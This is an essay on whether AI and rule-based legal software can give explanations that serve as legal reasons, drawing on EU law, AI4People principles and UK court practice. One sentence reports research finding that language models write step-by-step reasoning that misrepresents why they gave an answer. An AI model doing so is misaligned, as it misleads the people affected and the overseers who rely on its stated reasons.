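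The 2026 amendment may help more with the postcode problem. An agency that wants to know whether postcode stands in for ethnicity usually needs data on ethnicity, which is sensitive personal data. European Union law already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. Its preamble gives biased eligibility scoring for public permits and licences as an example. The permission does not require an agency to look for bias or to tell an applicant what it finds.

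Steging and colleagues had already run experiments close to those the paper recommended. They changed the training examples for the hospital benefit and retested their networks. They also tried a simpler version with only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant facts. The two larger networks learned both conditions in this version from ordinary examples, scoring about 98 per cent or more on each special test. The networks' failure to learn these conditions in the full version was therefore not due to a general inability to represent such rules.

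A system can also learn something that only resembles the rule. In Bench-Capon's original 1993 study, a network trained on better-chosen examples began to grant the benefit at about age 45 for women and 50 for men. The five-year difference was right, but both ages were 15 years too low. Reporting that "age and sex" mattered would have been accurate but would have hidden the error.

Special tests can also mislead. In the Dutch liability experiment, the test for whether an act was attributable to the person contained 128 cases, and the correct answer was "liable" in 112 of them. A network that always answered "liable" would have scored 87.5 per cent, which makes the reported scores of 91 to 94 per cent much less impressive. A certifier would need to check the network's performance separately on the cases where the act was not attributable.

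### Can a machine's explanation serve as a legal reason?

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, make a stronger claim. They argue that explanations addressed to the people affected cannot do most of what legal reasons do, and that a right to them may sometimes cause more harm than good. They identify four functions of giving reasons in law:

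- It improves decisions, because people who must justify a decision tend to take more care over it.
- It supports due process by giving the person something to rebut and a court something to review.
- It respects the autonomy of the person affected and of the decision-maker.
- It strengthens the decision-maker's authority, because people accept decisions more readily when they come with reasons.

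They conclude that machine explanations largely fail at everything except strengthening authority. An algorithm does not become more careful when a colleague or judge may read its reasons. XAI tools mostly produce approximations. Experts can use these as clues when looking for a fault, but most laypeople cannot interpret them. An organisation that wants to end a dispute can also choose or manipulate the explanation to do so.

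Explanations can persuade people even when they are empty or false. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with a justification that had no real content. They also cite a 2023 finding by Turpin and co-authors that language models can write step-by-step reasoning that systematically misrepresents why they gave an answer. An applicant who received such an explanation might accept an unlawful refusal she would otherwise have challenged.

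The weakest part of this case is the claim about better decisions, because it focuses on the machine and gives little weight to the people who design and deploy it. An agency that must tell every refused applicant how many points she lost for her postcode has a strong incentive to reconsider the deduction before using the system. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that such an effect may exist but consider it "probably diminished", and they give no evidence about its size.

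An official who makes the final decision may also take more care when giving reasons, but only if they think about those reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) warns that AI could supply overworked decision-makers with recommendations and reasons that are easy to rubber-stamp, and asks whether thinking is a duty they may not delegate. Article 14 of the AI Act requires systems to enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, but this awareness will not help much if they have no time to examine the case.

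The due-process objection has changed since 2023 because language models can now turn a technical chart into clear prose. Intelligibility is a smaller obstacle than it was, and the main problem is that the prose may not match what the system did. Gyevnar and colleagues want regulators to test explanations together with the systems they describe, while Wasserman Rozen and colleagues want policymakers to reconsider relying on explanations at all. Testing seems the better option for the benefits applicant, who might otherwise never learn about the postcode deduction. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet offer an alternative.

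Others think a machine can justify decisions. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that only the quality of the reasons matters, and that a system can give good ones without having motives. It adds that human motives are hidden too, so a system that gives reasons as good as a person's should be acceptable. This fits the definition of justification that Gyevnar and colleagues use, under which a justification need not describe how the system reached its decision.

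People often cannot judge the quality of a reason without knowing how the decision was made. Suppose that income is the only lawful criterion and the agency writes in its letter that the applicant "has not shown sufficient financial need". The reason looks good, and neither she nor a judge could discover from the letter that her income took only 8 points off her score and that she would have passed with 52 on the lawful criterion alone. To justify the refusal, the agency has to identify the grounds that actually determined the score and show that the law permits them.

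## Software in courts and public offices

In *Formalising law, or, the return of the Golem*, Schafer questions whether rule-based systems are well suited to justifying decisions just because their grounds are written down. He argues that putting law into formal language already requires value choices. He uses the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, to trace some of them, and proposes conditions for formalising law responsibly. Hand-coded legal software dates from the 1980s and still runs many legal apps and chatbots. Many people think it less likely than machine learning to create a dangerous "black box society".

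The fictional hospital benefit shows how such a choice can hide in readable code. A claimant whose husband is an in-patient must "live" less than 50 miles from the hospital. Suppose her home is 70 miles away, but she has been staying with her sister, 10 miles from the hospital, since he fell ill. A programmer could write the condition in two ways:

- distance from registered address < 50
- distance from current address < 50

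The first version refuses her and the second pays her. If her husband were an out-patient, the results would be reversed, because claimants would have to live further away. A registered address is easier to check and harder to fake, but the current address may better reflect the journeys she makes. The programmer is therefore weighing low administrative costs and fraud control against the purpose of the benefit. A refusal letter that gave her distance as 70 miles would describe the program accurately, but it would not show her that somebody had chosen between two meanings of "live".

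Readable code is still easier to correct, once somebody has noticed the choice of meaning. If a tribunal preferred the second meaning, a programmer could change one line, whereas correcting a neural network would probably take new training data.

### The AI4People principles

Schafer had already worked on this problem in 2021, when he chaired an expert group for AI4People, a forum that brings together European institutions, companies, civil society and the media, according to Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Schafer publishes Principles for Ethical Legal AI paper with expert group* (2021). The group had six academics and two members of Microsoft's government affairs staff. In their chapter on legal services, Schafer, Kutterer and colleagues set out 23 principles.

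One of these requires developers to document every design decision that in effect interprets, extends or limits the law, including who made it and on what authority. The record must be in language that non-specialists can read. For the hospital benefit, it would show whether a minister, an official or a contractor decided what "live" means. This helps only if the programmer realises that the word is ambiguous, which someone without legal training may not.

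The title "Legal services" is misleadingly narrow, because the group included legislatures, courts, public administration, prosecutors and police. It covered both rule-based systems and machine learning but left out general office software, such as billing. It chose not to rank uses by the money at stake, since legal aid for a small claim can matter as much to a poor person as a large commercial case does to a well-resourced company.

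Several of the 23 principles together describe the "rule-of-law risk assessment" promised in the introduction, though none has that title. Anyone proposing a legal tool should state what problem it solves, what it will not solve and what problems it may create. The assessment should be public, and opponents should not have to prove that the tool is harmful. Deciding not to build the tool is an acceptable result.

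The assessment must also cover the combined effect of many uses, because small disadvantages can accumulate. Schafer and colleagues give the example of a lawyer whose software predicts outcomes from past judgments. The lawyer advises a client with poor prospects to give up, which saves the client money, and someone assessing only this case would see only that benefit. But if every lawyer did this, cases of that kind would stop reaching the courts, and judges would have no chance to reconsider the law.

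Disadvantages can also accumulate for a single person. Suppose five systems check a benefits claimant, and each wrongly flags 2 per cent of people in general but 4 per cent of people from her area. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful flag is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 per cent for people in general

1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18.5 per cent for people from her area.

A difference of 2 percentage points at each check grows to about 9 points across the five systems. Someone auditing only one system might consider its 2-point difference acceptable.

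The group's work on explanation built on AI4People's 2018 general ethics framework, which Schafer also co-wrote. That framework added "explicability" to four principles familiar from medical ethics. Explicability meant that people should be able to understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it. The legal group goes further, and its principle of adequate justification requires a system's reasons to meet the standard the law sets for a judge or official in the same position. Its principle of sufficient explanation requires that people also be able to find out enough about how the decision was made to assign responsibility for errors. If that is impossible, those harmed should receive no-fault compensation or something similar.

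The group illustrates the need for both explanation and justification with a judge who is related to one of the parties. Even if the judge writes a flawless judgment, the other party should be able to challenge it because the procedure was unfair. Likewise, an agency that made a decision on an unlawful ground should not be able to defend it by finding a lawful ground afterwards.

The principle on contestation is more modest, requiring only that AI not limit a right to challenge a decision "where the legal system provides such a right", so a claimant with poor appeal rights gains nothing from it. Under the principle on redress, developers and buyers should identify adequate remedies and help people use them. Other principles make lawyers responsible for the tools they choose and prevent lawyers and officials from shifting their professional duties to a supplier.

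The group also thinks some decisions may call for a human even if the software is always right. When the UK Parliament debated automating social security decisions in the 1990s, one objection was that only benefit claimants would have to deal with the machine. This could suggest that the state had given up on them and was merely managing them. Explaining the machine's decisions better would not answer that objection. The group urges caution where being judged by one's peers also means being judged by fellow humans, but this leaves a lot of room for disagreement about which decisions those are.

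### Knowing and answering the case

Lawyers usually discuss these concerns as due process. A person should know the case against them, have a chance to answer it, receive reasons, and have an accountable person make the decision. In Europe, Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects much of this in court. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, explain that judges must give reasons and disclose the relevant documents they hold, but they found no case law on how these duties apply to AI that judges use.

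According to Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Schafer speaks at Artificial Intelligence in Legal Services Summit* (2019), Schafer was an expert witness for an inquiry into these questions by the Law Society of England and Wales, and in June 2019 he spoke at the summit where the Law Society presented the results to the Lord Chancellor. The commission that ran the inquiry interviewed more than 75 experts, and the recommendations are its own. When Schafer discussed certifying legal AI in 2018, he also considered what certification would mean for firms that insure lawyers against negligence claims, Edinburgh Law School reports.

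*Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System* (Veale, 2019), the commission's report, includes an example from the judge Sir Brian Leveson. A commercial provider had recovered messages from a wiped phone, and the defence wanted to know how. The scientist refused to explain, partly because the method was commercially confidential and partly because criminals might learn to avoid it. The defence could presumably read the messages, but it could not properly test whether the recovery was accurate or complete. Veale treats this as a threat to "equality of arms", the principle that each side should have equal access to relevant knowledge.

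Software can also affect how much a court learns about a defendant. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale estimates the risk that someone will reoffend, and probation staff used it to decide how much work to put into a report before sentencing. In 2004, offenders were considered low-risk, and could be given a same-day report, if they scored below 31 per cent and showed no sign of needing a full assessment of the risk of harm. By 2007 the threshold had risen to 76 per cent. A score of 60 per cent therefore came to count as "low risk" and no longer triggered full profiling before sentencing.

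The Ministry of Justice published the weights behind this scale, although Veale found no clear legal duty to do so. Publication helps researchers, but a defendant would also need to know that a low score had led to a shorter report, and what the report had left out. The GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions would probably not help the defendant, because a member of staff made the final choice of report.

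The commission doubted that individual explanation rights would achieve much in criminal justice, given the imbalance of power and the decline of legal aid. It put more weight on public oversight, including a national register of algorithmic systems. But it wanted each system to provide explanations of individual outputs that were good enough for people to decide whether to go to court. It also recommended that public bodies never outsource design decisions that involve value judgments. Schafer made a similar argument in the Golem chapter four years later.

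Metikoš and van Domselaar think the GDPR's right to explanation would apply only to "robot judges", since most court software assists a human. That reading may be too narrow, because a civil judge might rely on a score heavily enough for the SCHUFA ruling to apply. Metikoš and van Domselaar consider Article 86 of the AI Act a better fit, since it covers systems that help judges research facts and law. But until the postponed high-risk rules apply, litigants mostly have to use ordinary fair-trial rights.

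Schafer would probably not regard this as a legal vacuum. He rejected the complaint that law cannot keep up with technology in *We can’t get rid of human nature*, a Masaryk University interview given after he lectured on generative AI and the legal profession. He said that a court must decide a dispute even when no rule exists, and has to look for the closest analogy.

If a judge uses a language model to summarise the parties' documents, the choice of analogy could decide whether the parties see the summary. They would not normally see a note from a judge's assistant, but they should be able to read an expert's report and respond to it. The analogy with an expert's report seems better when the summary influences which arguments the judge considers, because a party cannot correct an omission without knowing about it.

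### Building legal reasons into the software

Some researchers try to make software reason in a form that lawyers can argue with. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, starts from CATO, a program for American trade secrets law. His approach addresses part of Schafer's concern, although he wrote before the Golem chapter.

CATO describes cases by "factors", typical facts that favour one side, with 13 for each side. To argue for a company that claims someone stole its secret, the program cites the most similar case that such a company won. It then gives the opponent's reply, which points out a difference between the two cases or cites a case that went the other way, and finally the company's answer.

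In one of Bench-Capon's examples, a rival bribed an employee to get a company's information. The company had taken security measures, but it had also disclosed the information to outsiders, and competitors could work it out by examining the product. The rival relies on the fact that competitors could work it out. A program that treats all factors alike could respond that the rival had bribed someone. This is a valid move in the formal model but makes little legal sense, because bribery concerns how the rival got the information, and the dispute at this point is whether the information was secret.

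Bench-Capon therefore groups the factors under the issues a court must decide, such as whether the information was valuable, whether the company kept it secret and whether the rival used improper means. The program can then cite a relevant precedent, a case against the Jack Daniel distillery about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The court held that being easy to copy did not by itself stop a recipe from being a trade secret. The rival could reply that the recipe was for a unique product, whereas the company's product is not unique. This gives the losing side something specific to dispute, which a list of numerical weights usually does not.

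The program still depends on value choices. To make the example work, Bench-Capon counts the company's security measures as evidence that the information was valuable as well as evidence that the company kept it secret. Otherwise the company would have no factor to set against the ease of copying on the question of value, and it would lose. He defends this choice with the Lynchburg Lemonade judgment and may well be right, but it is an interpretation of the law, and it decides the case. The AI4People group wants developers to document decisions of this kind. Bench-Capon warns that the analysis of cases into factors is his own and that nobody should rely on it in court.

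Combining such a program with machine learning creates a further difficulty. In one design that Bench-Capon discusses, a learned model finds the factors in a case and the program uses them to explain the outcome. The parties can then inspect the legal argument, but they may not know why the model found that the company had taken security measures. In another design, the argument program runs alongside a model that predicts the outcome. The program could produce a good legal argument for a result that the model reached on other grounds.

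Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, argue more broadly that software that constructs and weighs arguments suits law better than other explanation methods, because legal conclusions depend on values and can be defeated by new arguments. One technique they describe represents a precedent as two opposing rules and a third that determines which takes priority.

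This could improve the code for the hospital benefit. One rule would refuse claimants with a distant registered address, another would accept those staying near the hospital, and a third would record which of the two prevails. The claimant could see that "live" had two possible meanings, and a tribunal could reverse the priority without rewriting the other rules. Somebody would still have to set the initial priority. Prajescu and Confalonieri conclude that argumentation is the best available approach, but they also list testing it in courts as an open problem. Their conclusion therefore rests more on how well argumentation fits legal reasoning than on evidence that it benefits litigants or judges.

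### What courts use now

Most systems in courts assist judges and staff. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe German software that categorises and searches cases, a Dutch pilot in which a language model helps judges write criminal verdicts, and a Swedish tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. ADELE, a pilot for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict the outcome of a case but gives only a general description of how it works. Brazil's INACIA uses a language model to assess whether cases are well grounded in law and gives specific reasons for each classification, though these help a litigant only if they reflect how the system reached it.

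How much explanation a court owes also depends on what contestation is for. If the aim is to minimise the combined cost of errors and procedures, a court might accept an opaque tool that saves enough time, or skip explanations for minor traffic cases. Metikoš and van Domselaar cite the reply that low-stakes decisions can have a large effect in aggregate, which is the AI4People group's point about accumulation. Under a rights-based view, savings for the court alone would not justify withholding an explanation. Metikoš and van Domselaar lean towards a relational approach, which means treating litigants as social beings and asking whether a right to explanation works for them in practice.

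There is little evidence about practice. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, reviewed AI in UK administrative, civil and family justice for the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable funder of social research. She mapped 45 tools in use or development and found public evaluations for only a small minority. No study examined the effects on people whose cases were sorted, advised on or decided with the help of AI. The evaluations mostly covered how much time staff said they saved and whether they liked the output.

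Current uses of AI in British courts give little support to the fear of a machine judge. Scotland's courts service does not use AI for judicial decisions and is not considering doing so. In England and Wales, judges have had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat since April 2025, and a senior judge, Lord Justice Birss, has described using AI for transcription, administrative tasks and finding inconsistencies in draft judgments. In September 2025 a tax tribunal judge became the first in England and Wales to confirm in a reported decision that they had used Copilot. The judge used it to summarise the parties' documents and made all the evaluative judgments personally.

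That disclosure is good practice because it tells the parties there is something to ask about. The concern about accountability is harder to dismiss, because policy and judicial guidance treat human oversight as the main safeguard, yet Sargeant found no evaluation of a UK deployment that tested whether this oversight works. A judge can be fully responsible for a decision and still miss an argument that the summary left out. Transcription carries a similar risk, since speech recognition can invent text and may handle some accents less reliably. One wrong sentence may be harmless, but if the errors fall mainly on speakers with certain accents, they create the kind of systematic disadvantage that the AI4People group warned about.

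Argumentation-based systems have had little influence on these purchases. UK bodies mostly use general-purpose commercial models, whose weights and training data outsiders cannot inspect. Yet Sargeant cites evidence that specialised legal models are more reliable for UK legal tasks. She suspects that commercial availability has shaped deployment more than evidence about what serves users. Her review largely excludes criminal justice and basic rule-based automation, so it cannot show how often public bodies use hand-written code that contains hidden choices.

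Many people also use AI that no court or agency provided. By May 2026, the UK had 64 recorded cases involving poor use of language models, some with invented legal references, and 37 arose from people representing themselves. The AI4People group wanted software that does a lawyer's work to offer protection equivalent to a lawyer's, including insurance and an independent complaints process. A general-purpose chatbot normally provides neither, so a litigant who relies on a false citation bears the consequences alone.
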